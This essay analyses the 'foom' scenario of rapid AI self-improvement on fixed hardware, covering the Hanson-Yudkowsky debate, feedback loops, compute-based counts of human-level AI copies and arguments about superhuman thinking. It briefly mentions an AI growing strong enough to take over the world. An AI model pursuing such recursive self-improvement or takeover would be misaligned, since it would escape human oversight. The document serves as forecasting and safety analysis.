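# Von Neumann-level AI software on fixed hardware: the "foom" scenario of rapid software improvement

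## The scenario and the premises it needs

"Foom" is an informal name for AI going from about human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, mainly because its software improves. In the strong form of the scenario, a company already has AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable person. The software then improves, through a chain of smaller advances or one large discovery, while the company adds few or no computers. Days or weeks later, the same machines do more intellectual work than all the world's human scientists combined, and each system thinks at least as well as the best of those scientists. The usual example of such a scientist is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and gave his name to the standard computer design. "Von Neumann-level" is a rough comparison, since nobody has a test for it.

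The world has about 10 million scientists, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. If they all work full time, they do 10 million researcher-years of work every year, or about 27,000 a day. In the scenario, the machines pass that daily rate within weeks of reaching human level.

### Compute, software and orders of magnitude

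Compute means computing capacity, either the chips available or the number of operations they carry out. AI developers use it for training, inference and experiments. Training produces a model by having a program make a vast number of small adjustments to the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training data and score well on practice tasks. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A company can run as many copies of a model at once as its chips have room for, and set them to work on different problems. In experiments, researchers try out new ideas. All three uses draw on the same chips, so when the stock of chips is fixed, more compute for one use leaves less for the others.

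Software here means everything besides hardware that makes an AI system better, including algorithms, training methods, data, and the programs that let the model use tools or check its work. If a new training method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, software efficiency has risen tenfold, or one order of magnitude (two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, three a factor of 1,000). The company's existing chips can now do what would have taken ten times as many with the old method. Effective compute is the product of compute and software efficiency. The company can use the gain to run more copies or to build a better model, but the two are not equivalent, just as ten average physicists are not equivalent to one von Neumann.

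80,000 Hours reports that the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has grown more than threefold per year over the past five years. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one jump in ability as large as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models. If software efficiency of every kind grew threefold a year, software alone would take about six years to produce one such jump. A foom would require at least that much progress within weeks.

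### From Good's machine to "foom"

The idea behind "foom" is older than the word. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and finds an early version of the intelligence explosion argument in a 1959 text by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good's famous statement of the argument came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the passage that Davidson and colleagues quote, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

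Good's premises are not enough to support his conclusion. His definition puts the machine far above every human before the explosion begins, whereas a foom begins at about human level. He doesn't say how much each machine improves on its designer, how long a round of design takes, or whether the better machine needs new hardware. He also expected the machine too early. Organism.earth's collection of his quotations includes his forecast that it would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century.

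The word "foom", which imitates the sound of a sudden burst, became attached to the idea in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", by which he meant one taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. However, he explained "FOOM" by its result, an AI far smarter than anything else around that could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. The book's foreword uses the word for the process of AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. The result could occur without that process, because AI could reach the ability Yudkowsky described through thirty years of steady progress.

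The 2008 debate also assumed fixed hardware, though less strictly. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to carry AIs "to near the limits of their current hardware", but he also allowed for resource overhangs, his term for large stocks of computing power or other resources that an AI could seize all at once. He didn't insist that foom would take only days, and he thought his argument would still hold if it took two years. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential operations in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He considered that range narrow, and thought a process with no reason to match human timescales was unlikely to fall within it. The version with fixed chips and a deadline of weeks is therefore harder to defend than his.

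Hanson objected first to the size of the growth. He understood the claim to mean that one AI could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week, and he estimated that its total capacity to do things would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before it mastered nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), and more after that. Hanson also objected to the mechanism. He argued that dozens of factors in an economy speed each other up, and the usual result is still steady exponential growth. In his view, anyone can derive an explosion on paper by picking two factors that feed each other and leaving out diminishing returns.

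They also disagreed about whether a single project would outrun everyone else. Yudkowsky noted that Hanson disputed this "local" part of the claim, while most critics disputed "fast". In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson still described the claim as one about a "small project machine in a basement" that becomes enormously powerful over a weekend. The strong scenario above starts from a company with large data centres and AI already at human level, so its AI needs to improve far less than the basement machine. Hanson's point about the mechanism applies to both scenarios.

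### Three feedback loops and their delays

AI could speed up its own development through hardware as well as software, and Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI does the research and engineering of an AI company, producing better AI that does the next round. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design work of firms such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines used to make them. In the chip production loop, robots do everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. They expect the loops to start in that order and add to one another, so each explosion in the table below includes the loops of the rows above it.

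| Newest loop | Main delay in each round | Explosion | Chance that progress accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading model | software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | many months to make a new stock of chips | AI-technology | about 75% |
| Chip production | years to build a chip factory | full-stack | about 90% |

The percentages are judgements by Davidson and colleagues, informed by past returns to research. They leave aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. "Accelerates" here means that each step up in ability takes less time than the one before. The odds rise down the table because each added loop brings further gains, but the speed falls.

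Software could improve fastest because nobody has to manufacture it. A company can copy a better algorithm to every machine it owns on the day it is ready. A better chip design can go into production within weeks, but at the growth rates Davidson and colleagues use, factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. AI companies can also generate the data they need to automate software research, and they have direct access to their own working methods. But specialists at other firms hold the knowledge needed to make chips, and they pass much of it from master to apprentice.

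Even so, the three-month training run makes a foom in the strict sense harder to achieve. A loop that retrained its leading model from scratch each round would complete four rounds a year. To finish within weeks, it would have to either get most of its gains from changes that need no full retraining, such as fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model in much less time, or make early discoveries that speed up training many times over.

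Most people who expect a software explosion now expect a slower one. 80,000 Hours reports that people took an overnight foom seriously in early discussions, but that few find it plausible today because experiments and training runs take time. It says that those who expect fast change think the explosion would take 3 to 12 months, while those who expect slower change, many of them economists, focus on chips and robots and expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. In one of its examples, three years' worth of software progress happens in one year, and 10 million digital workers become about 270 million smarter ones on the same chips. That would transform the world, but it would take most of a year longer than the strong scenario allows.

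### The premises

The strong scenario rests on seven claims if it goes by way of the loop, and on five if one discovery does the work. Both routes need these four:

- (1) Existing chips can run many human-level minds at once.
- (2) Much better thinking is possible on the same hardware.
- (3) Large software gains remain to be found.
- (7) More thinking quickly becomes more science.

The loop route, which is recursive self-improvement in the usual sense, adds three:

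- (4) AI can do AI research alone, without people.
- (5) A fixed stock of chips does not throttle that research.
- (6) Each gain speeds up the next.

The single-discovery route puts one claim in their place:

- (4′) One new algorithm makes the jump by itself.

Premise (1) sets the starting point. Suppose the company's chips could run 10,000 copies of an AI that works at the pace of a human scientist. Software improvements would then have to increase that number 1,000-fold to match 10 million scientists. If the chips could run 10 million copies from the start, the AI would match human science on its first day without any improvement in software. The effect on the world might be much the same, but the cause would be an existing surplus of hardware rather than explosive self-improvement.

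Premises (2) and (3) sound similar, but one could hold without the other. Programmers might cut the computation needed to run an AI by a factor of a thousand without changing how well each copy thinks. Premise (3) would then hold, but it would not support premise (2). The result would be many competent researchers, none of them at von Neumann's level.

On the loop route, (4) removes the human researchers, who would otherwise set the pace, and (5) concerns the experiments that the AI researchers still have to run. Premise (6) concerns whether doubling research effort more than doubles what the research yields, which Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats as the key issue. Davidson and colleagues assume (4) when they give even odds to acceleration through software. Those odds bear on (6) and cover acceleration at any speed, including acceleration over years. They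 also point out that replacing people with AI could make progress much faster in one step even if progress did not accelerate from there.

A single discovery, which a human could make, would make (4), (5) and (6) unnecessary, but this requires a stronger claim about what there is to discover. After a live debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that it was quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation in AI design powerful enough to take it from tiny to dominant within a few weeks. In an earlier post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he compared minds to cities. He argued that New York works well because people got many details right over a long time, and that nobody expects a sudden theory of cities that would let its discoverer build a vastly better one.

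A conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise it needs is moderately likely. If each of the seven claims on the loop route has a probability of 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the claims are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21%. At 70% each, it is about 8%. The second route, the single discovery, adds little if it has an independent 10% chance. With the other claims at 80%, the four shared premises all hold with probability 0.8<sup>4</sup>, about 41%, and at least one route is open with probability 1 − (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>) × (1 − 0.1), about 56%. The product is about 23%, roughly two percentage points more than for the loop route alone.

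The premises are not independent, however, so multiplying their separate probabilities can be badly misleading. If all seven were either true together or false together, the chance on the loop route would be 80%, not 21%. Some premises do make others more likely. A large enough stock of chips, for example, makes (1) true and helps with (5). Other premises may make each other less likely, since a company that reached human level only by using up most of the available software gains would have fewer left for (3). Each premise's probability should therefore be estimated assuming the earlier ones are true. Even then, someone who splits the argument into fifteen premises and is reluctant to give any of them more than 90% will end up with about 20% at most, whatever the evidence.

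## How many human-level minds existing computers could run

Premise (1) depends on the number of operations per second a company's chips can perform, divided by the number one human-level mind needs. Companies know the first number well. Researchers can estimate the second from the human brain or from the AI models that already run on such chips, and the two estimates can differ by a factor of several hundred.

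### Estimates from the brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The first estimates how many operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers) a computer would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks. The second scales up to the whole brain from a part whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina. The third calculates an upper bound from the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle, which sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase information. The fourth uses the rate at which parts of the brain communicate, but Carlsmith did not vet those estimates.

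He gave most weight to the first method, which suggests that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would be enough. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough, and less than 10% likely that the task requires more than 10<sup>21</sup>. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, so 10<sup>15</sup> allows ten operations per synapse per second. The low end of his main range allows one operation per synapse every ten seconds, and the high end allows a thousand per second.

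These figures assume the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. A computer need not work the way a brain does, so the figures are not minimums. They also assume that memory and data transfer keep up with the arithmetic, which they often don't in practice. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every synapse and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step.

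### Estimates from current models

A language model writes in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) that the model uses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters at a time, which implies 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

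The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a person's work. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is a little over 8 tokens a second. At 300 billion operations per token, a model generating tokens at that rate needs about 2.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, about 1/400 of Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup>.

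But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought. METR, a nonprofit, tests AI on tasks it has timed people doing. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, while a person's thinking in that hour amounts to about 30,000 tokens. By this measure, running one human-level mind takes roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which is within Carlsmith's range.

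Epoch AI combined the two measures and concluded that the chips OpenAI used for running models could do the work of about 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. If each simulated brain needed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the same chips could run about 100,000 of them. The first figure is about 70 times the second, although the article gives the ratio as 500, which does not fit its own figures. The ratio is this high partly because the people work eight hours a day, while the simulated brains run continuously. Adjusting for that reduces it to about 20.

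The rest reflects uncertainty about how much computation a human-level mind needs. GPT-5 can't do everything a scientist does, and a model that could might need far more parameters, or far more tokens per problem. Estimates based on the computation today's models use assume that the missing abilities would require little more. On the other hand, Carlsmith's figure covers the whole brain, including the parts that handle sight and movement, and an AI doing physics on a computer may not need an equivalent of all of them.

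### From training chips to copies

A company that has just trained a model owns enough chips to run a huge number of copies of it. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the three feedback loops, estimated the number for GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. He also assumed that the model had 500 billion parameters and therefore needed 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. At that rate, the chips could produce 3 million tokens per second. If a person's thinking, writing and speaking amount to 10 tokens per second, the chips could run 300,000 copies at human speed.

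The number is so large because training processes a vast amount of text in a few months. Under the rule of thumb Davidson used, a model of that size is trained on about 10 trillion tokens. A person reading 10 tokens a second would need more than 30,000 years to get through them, and the chips processed them in 115 days. Training on a token also takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so the same chips can process tokens even faster when they run the model instead of training it.

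The same reasoning works for a large data centre of 2026. *Counting AGIs* projects from past growth that the largest training run of 2026 will use about 9.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Finishing it in 100 days, a common length for such runs, takes 1.12 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. This projected speed is very close to Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips OpenAI was using to run models in 2025. Dividing it by each estimate of the operations per second a mind needs gives the number of minds the data centre could run at human speed. The last column counts each mind as three full-time researchers because it can work around the clock.

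| Yardstick for one mind | Operations per second | Minds at human speed | Researcher-years per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, high end | 10<sup>17</sup> | 1,100 | 3,400 |
| Brain, Carlsmith's best guess | 10<sup>15</sup> | 110,000 | 340,000 |
| Brain, low end | 10<sup>13</sup> | 11 million | 34 million |
| GPT-5, 1 million tokens per hour of work | 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.3 million | 4 million |
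| GPT-5, 100,000 tokens per hour of work | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 13 million | 40 million |
| GPT-5, as many tokens as a person | 2.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 45 million | 130 million |

The estimates in the table span a factor of about 40,000, and the number of scientists in the world, 10 million, falls in the middle. Even the best-guess brain row gives a workforce far larger than any AI company's research staff. The token rows may be several times too high, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training models.

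The table also assumes that the company stops doing everything else. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, published in Inference Magazine, objects that if the training chips are running copies, none are left to train the next model. Its guess is that AI companies will use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. It argues that a company gains nothing by running digital researchers whose ideas are no better than those of its best people, because the copies take chips away from experiments. This objection is serious while AI is trying to improve itself, but it matters less at the end of the process, when the company could use all its chips for science.

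### More copies or faster ones

Computers that can run four million copies at human speed could instead run fewer copies that each think faster, but their total output would be lower. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, and one read can serve many copies at once. To make each copy faster, the company spreads the model over more chips and serves fewer copies at a time, so the chips spend more of their time reading memory and exchanging results.

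In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses a rule from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a company can replace k<sup>3</sup> copies of an AI with one that is k<sup>2</sup> times as fast. Total output then falls by a factor of k. With k = 2, eight copies become one that thinks four times as fast, and total output halves.

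A middling figure for GPT-5 on METR's tasks is 4 million human-speed minds. If copies naturally run at five times human speed, as Aschenbrenner supposes, the data centre holds 800,000 of them. Making them six times faster, or 30 times human speed, requires k to be about 2.45 and leaves about 54,000 copies doing the work of 1.6 million people.

Two physical limits could make the exchange worse. The first is memory. Each copy needs its own memory for the material it is working on, and Epoch AI notes that with long documents, the speed of reading memory usually limits chips more than arithmetic does. A copy working from months of notes therefore uses more of the hardware than one answering a short question. The second limit is that a model has to finish one token before it starts the next, and each token passes through the model's layers in order, so extra chips eventually stop making it faster.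 To run at 30 times human speed, a copy would have to produce 250 tokens a second if it needs no more tokens than a person does, or roughly 2,600 if it needs as many as GPT-5 does on METR's tasks.

### The published counts

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from a research nonprofit, starts with AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Its main illustration has 30,000 such systems, which implies a company with about 1,000 researchers. Multiplying 30,000 by 30 gives 900,000 researcher-years of work per year. (If the factor of 30 is thinking speed alone, round-the-clock work would roughly triple that.)

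Forethought then borrows a conversion from *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt suggests that a company could use each tenfold gain in effective compute to run about 3 times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, and also make each copy more capable. He considers this one plausible way to divide the gain and thinks a better one may exist. Six tenfold gains, a millionfold in all, give about 1,000 times as many copies at 4 times the speed. This raises the quantity of work about 4,000-fold, and the rest of the gain makes each copy more capable. Applying this to Forethought's starting point gives 30 million AIs at 120 times human speed, or 3.6 billion researcher-years per year.

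Aschenbrenner's initial count is much higher. He expected tens of millions of chips by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. At the price OpenAI then charged for GPT-4 Turbo, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens, so the fleet would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the fleet would match nearly 200 million people. After setting half the chips aside for experiments, he arrived at about 100 million.

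AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. This count comes after large software gains, so it isn't the size of the workforce when those gains begin. The table compares the published counts with the world's 10 million scientists.

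| Estimate | Copies | Speed | Human equivalents | Compared with human science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought, start | 30,000 | 30× | 900,000 | 9% |
| Redwood Research, start | 20,000 | 50× | 1 million | 10% |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | not given | not given | 7 million | 70% |
| AI 2027, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50× | 50 million | 5 times |
| Situational Awareness, 2027 | not given | not given | 100 million | 10 times |
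| Forethought, after a millionfold gain | 30 million | 120× | 3.6 billion | 360 times |
| Redwood Research, after a millionfold gain | 20 million | 200× | 4 billion | 400 times |

Much of the disagreement about the starting number of minds comes from the number of tokens assumed per hour of human work. Aschenbrenner assumes 6,000, but GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million for the same amount of work on METR's tasks. Using those figures cuts his estimate from 100 million minds to between 600,000 and 6 million, a range that includes Forethought's estimate of 900,000.

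His estimate of how many faster copies the company could run also looks too high. Using Steinhardt's rule with k = 5, he says the company could exchange its workforce for about 1 million copies at 100 times human speed. But he got the 100 million by dividing total tokens by one person's tokens, so that figure already includes each copy's speed. At five times human speed, the workforce would be 20 million copies, and the exchange would leave about 160,000.

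If the lower counts are right, the starting workforce does about a tenth as much work as the world's scientists, and the strong scenario depends on later software gains. It needs much less than a millionfold gain. On Greenblatt's conversion, Forethought's 900,000 would reach 10 million after effective compute had grown roughly 60-fold. If all the improvement went into running more copies at the same quality and speed, it would be enough for each copy to need an eleventh of the compute. Greenblatt's median guess is a millionfold gain in the first year after AI takes over AI research. At a constant growth rate, the AIs would then overtake human science in the fourth month, too late for a foom. On Aschenbrenner's count, the AIs would be ahead of human science from the start.

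### Whether a copy's year is worth a researcher's year

All these comparisons multiply the number of copies by their speed, as if thirty people working for a year did the same as one person working for thirty years. In research, the thirty people usually get less done, because they duplicate effort and wait for each other's results. Greenblatt and Mallen account for this by raising the size of the workforce to the power of 0.7, so that doubling the number of researchers counts as making the same researchers 1.6 times faster. Forethought uses a power of 0.6, so thirty times as many workers count as 7.7 times the labour, while workers who think thirty times as fast count as thirty times the labour.

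This discount helps the starting AI workforces in a comparison with human science, because the 10 million humans are the larger and slower group. Forethought's starting workforce has 0.3% as many members as human science, each 30 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.6, it does about 90% as much as human science, and with 0.7, about half. Greenblatt's, which is smaller and faster, does between 65% and 120% as much. After the millionfold gain, Forethought's 30 million AIs do about 230 to 260 times as much as human science, compared with 360 times without the discount. These exponents are rough judgements about teams working in one field, and applying them to all of science is speculative. They still suggest that the starting workforce could come closer to matching human science than the simple count implies.

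Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they have the same training and blind spots. A thousand copies given one problem may try the same few ideas, whereas a thousand scientists bring different educations and hunches. A company could reduce the overlap by giving copies different problems and different material to study, but the exponents above don't show how far that would work. If 99% of the final workforce's work were duplication, 36 million researcher-years per year would remain, still more than three times what human scientists do. The same loss at the start would cut Forethought's 900,000 to 9,000.

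A copy also works under different conditions from a person. Greenblatt's factor of 50 comes mostly from things other than raw speed: 3 for working all hours without tiring, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the effort spent on each step and handing easy work to a model that uses less compute. The product is 60, which he rounds down. Davidson also uses a factor of 3 for sleep and leisure, and adds a factor of 2 for better motivation. *Counting AGIs* accepts the factor of 3 but doubts the factor for motivation, because early human-level AI might waste time in ways people don't, such as going in circles on a problem.

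The essay also shows that inefficient thinking could easily shrink the workforce. If a model needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person to reach human level, the same chips do a thousandth of the work. This would cut the most optimistic estimate in the data centre table from 130 million researcher-years to 130,000, about 1% of human science. On the other hand, Aschenbrenner points out that a company has to teach a skill to only one copy, which it can then duplicate, while every human scientist spends years in training. This would help the company most when it moved its AIs into a new field, where a human workforce of the same size would have to start by studying.

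## What better thinking on the same hardware would mean

In the counts above, each copy is one more competent researcher, but premise (2) is about how well each copy thinks. To judge that premise, we have to distinguish better thinking from faster thinking and from more copies, which a company could also get from its chips.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and reference entries on the Effective Altruism Forum give his definitions. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system in many general fields (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast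 as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

That last phrase is vague. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter guide from an online reading group on the book, explains it as the ability to do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. This suggests that a mind thinks better, and not just faster, if it solves problems that no number of ordinary minds would solve in any reasonable time.

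The test needs a time limit because, without one, almost any mind could produce almost any answer, and the results wouldn't show which minds were better. Given unlimited time and paper, a person could work through every step of a program that simulates von Neumann. Yudkowsky points out that even someone incapable of learning linear algebra could do this, and would still not understand linear algebra.

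Thirty people usually get less done than one person working thirty times as fast. Groups bring more varied knowledge to a problem, though a fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. For example, a large population of fast but ordinary AI researchers might design a better mind. So on the loop route, the company doesn't need better thinking at the start. But a better design has to exist, and the ordinary researchers have to find it within weeks.

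### Two theorems and four ways to attack them

An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. The first theorem needs 20 ideas, each building on the one before. A competent mathematician takes six months to find each idea, and von Neumann takes one month. The second theorem depends on a single idea that is very far from the usual methods, so a competent mathematician has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it in a year of work, while von Neumann has a one-in-five chance.

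A thousand competent mathematicians find each of the 20 ideas within hours, because so many of them are looking. They then need about two weeks to check and absorb each one before anyone can build on it.

| Who works on it | Theorem needing 20 ideas in a row | Theorem needing one rare idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 competent mathematicians | 9 months | 1,000 years |
| 1 competent mathematician, 100 times faster | 5 weeks | 10,000 years |
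| von Neumann | 20 months | 5 years |
| von Neumann, 100 times faster | 6 days | 18 days |

Everyone proves the first theorem, and the fast but ordinary mathematician finishes before von Neumann, who works at normal speed. Proving that theorem would therefore not be evidence of better thinking. The ordinary mathematicians make no useful progress on the second theorem, even if they work faster or there are more of them.

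Even so, the result depends on how many ordinary minds are available. Ten million competent mathematicians, a number within the range of estimates for a large data centre, would find the rare idea in about five weeks. They would also recognise it, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If the chance were one in ten billion a year instead, they would need a thousand years. A company with millions of copies could therefore solve many problems that seem to call for genius, and premise (2) would matter mainly for ideas that ordinary minds almost never have or cannot grasp. With only 100,000 copies, finding the original rare idea would take ten years, so better thinking would matter much sooner.

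Yudkowsky gives a real example of one excellent mind competing against many ordinary ones. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet. The team chose its moves by majority vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move and four young chess stars coordinating. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, although the team played far better than its best members could have alone. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which weakens the evidence considerably. Voting is also a crude way to combine thinking, and copies of one AI could share their analysis more fully.

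### The argument from human differences

The case for premise (2) begins with von Neumann. Yudkowsky uses him to mark the top of the human range because of his reputation, and quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's pointed to a species superior to man. These are colleagues' impressions, not measurements. But nobody disputes that von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person without having a brain twice the size.

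Brain size explains little of the difference in intelligence between people. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017) cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a factor of about 1.4. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and measured IQ at about 0.3, which accounts for only 9% of the variation, and childhood nutrition or disease may cause part of that correlation. Most of the difference must therefore come from how brains are organised and what people learn, both of which would count as software in a computer.

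Von Neumann is also an existence proof, because if a computer can match the brain's processing, some program would let it think as well as he did. That is enough for the part of the strong scenario in which each system equals the best human scientists. But a company couldn't learn from this how to find such a program, or whether a small change to an existing AI would produce one.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argues that the change from an ordinary brain to von Neumann's must have been small. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex machinery in a species that reproduces sexually is therefore nearly universal, and von Neumann had the same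 machinery as everyone else. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, so the best human's ability is weak evidence of the upper limit.

Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress, interprets the same variation differently. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she notes that every generation acquires new harmful mutations. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Von Neumann may simply have had fewer broken parts than most people. In that case, his ability shows how well the human design can work, but we can't use the gap between him and an average scientist to judge how easy it would be to surpass him.

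Grace also found that chess programs took about fifty years to progress from beating the worst human players to beating the best. If Einstein and an average person were nearly equal, programs should have crossed that gap quickly. Of the explanations Alexander considers, the one he finds most surprising is that the human range is enormous. On an imaginary scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI improving at a steady pace would then need a long time to cross the human range, but intelligence could also grow very far once the basic design works. The chess record is an uncertain guide to a software foom because chess programs also ran on ever faster computers during those decades.

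Individual genius may also level off. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and no one stands out as having been ten times as able as Einstein or von Neumann. If small changes in brain organisation kept producing large gains, one might expect such a person by now. But all of those people had the same basic brain design, with slow neurons and a skull small enough to pass through the birth canal, and a limit on that design need not apply to others. This answers an argument against better minds, but it is not evidence that they are possible.

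Yudkowsky thinks human thinking is far from optimal, because people make elementary errors of reasoning and most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The errors of reasoning are more relevant evidence than the arithmetic, because an AI that can use a calculator would already have the gain from better arithmetic before a foom began.

### How unequal scientific output is

Scientists differ greatly in how much they publish. Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, found in 1926 that the number of authors who write *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. For every hundred authors with one paper in a field, there is about one with ten. If this rule held exactly, about 61% of authors would publish only once.

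In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested how modest differences between people could produce large differences in research output. Writing a paper takes several abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and persisting through revisions. If output depends on the product of eight such factors, someone who is 50% better at each will produce about 26 times as much (1.5<sup>8</sup>). By the same arithmetic, moderate improvements in many of an AI's skills would greatly increase its research output, without any single breakthrough in intelligence. But an AI that is excellent at seven of the skills and very bad at the eighth would produce little.

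None of this measures how well anyone thinks, since a famous scientist also gets more students, money and readers. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims that a model in which people cite whoever others have already cited explains nearly all the inequality in citations, but the comment includes no data. The same commenter says that James Watson and Francis Crick were racing against rivals who would have found the structure of DNA within months. Both men did impressive work afterwards, but by then they had fame, funding and freedom, so it is hard to tell how much of it was due to talent.

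An AI company could copy some of these other causes more easily than others. If von Neumann owed much of his lead to his education, that doesn't weaken premise (2), because training counts as software and every copy of an AI inherits it. Luck is harder to copy, because a copy of a scientist who happened to work in the right field in the right year wouldn't have the same opportunities. Good colleagues fall somewhere in between, because copies of one model may share the same blind spots.

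Von Neumann is also an unreliable measure of ability because how impressive a mind looks can depend on when it works. In a pessimistic scenario that Yudkowsky describes but doesn't endorse, engineers build an AI of von Neumann's ability, but it does much less interesting work than he did because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. A physicist commenting on the reading guide describes this happening in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The early Nobel-winning experiments were fairly simple, but within several years a publishable result required stacking multiple flawless layers with great precision.

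Even perfect data on human output would cover only the human range. The data can show that brains of similar size differ greatly, but not whether a mind twice as far above average as von Neumann would do twice as much as he did, a thousand times as much, or hardly any more.

### The argument from apes

Believers in foom look beyond the human range by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two share about 95% of their genetic material, according to MIRI's reply to Chollet, and a few million years of evolution separate modern humans from ancestors with ape-sized brains. Yet only humans have built rockets and travelled to the Moon. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) argues that people owe their dominance to their brains, not to muscles or teeth. If a modest biological change made that much difference, a modest change to an AI's software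 might do the same.

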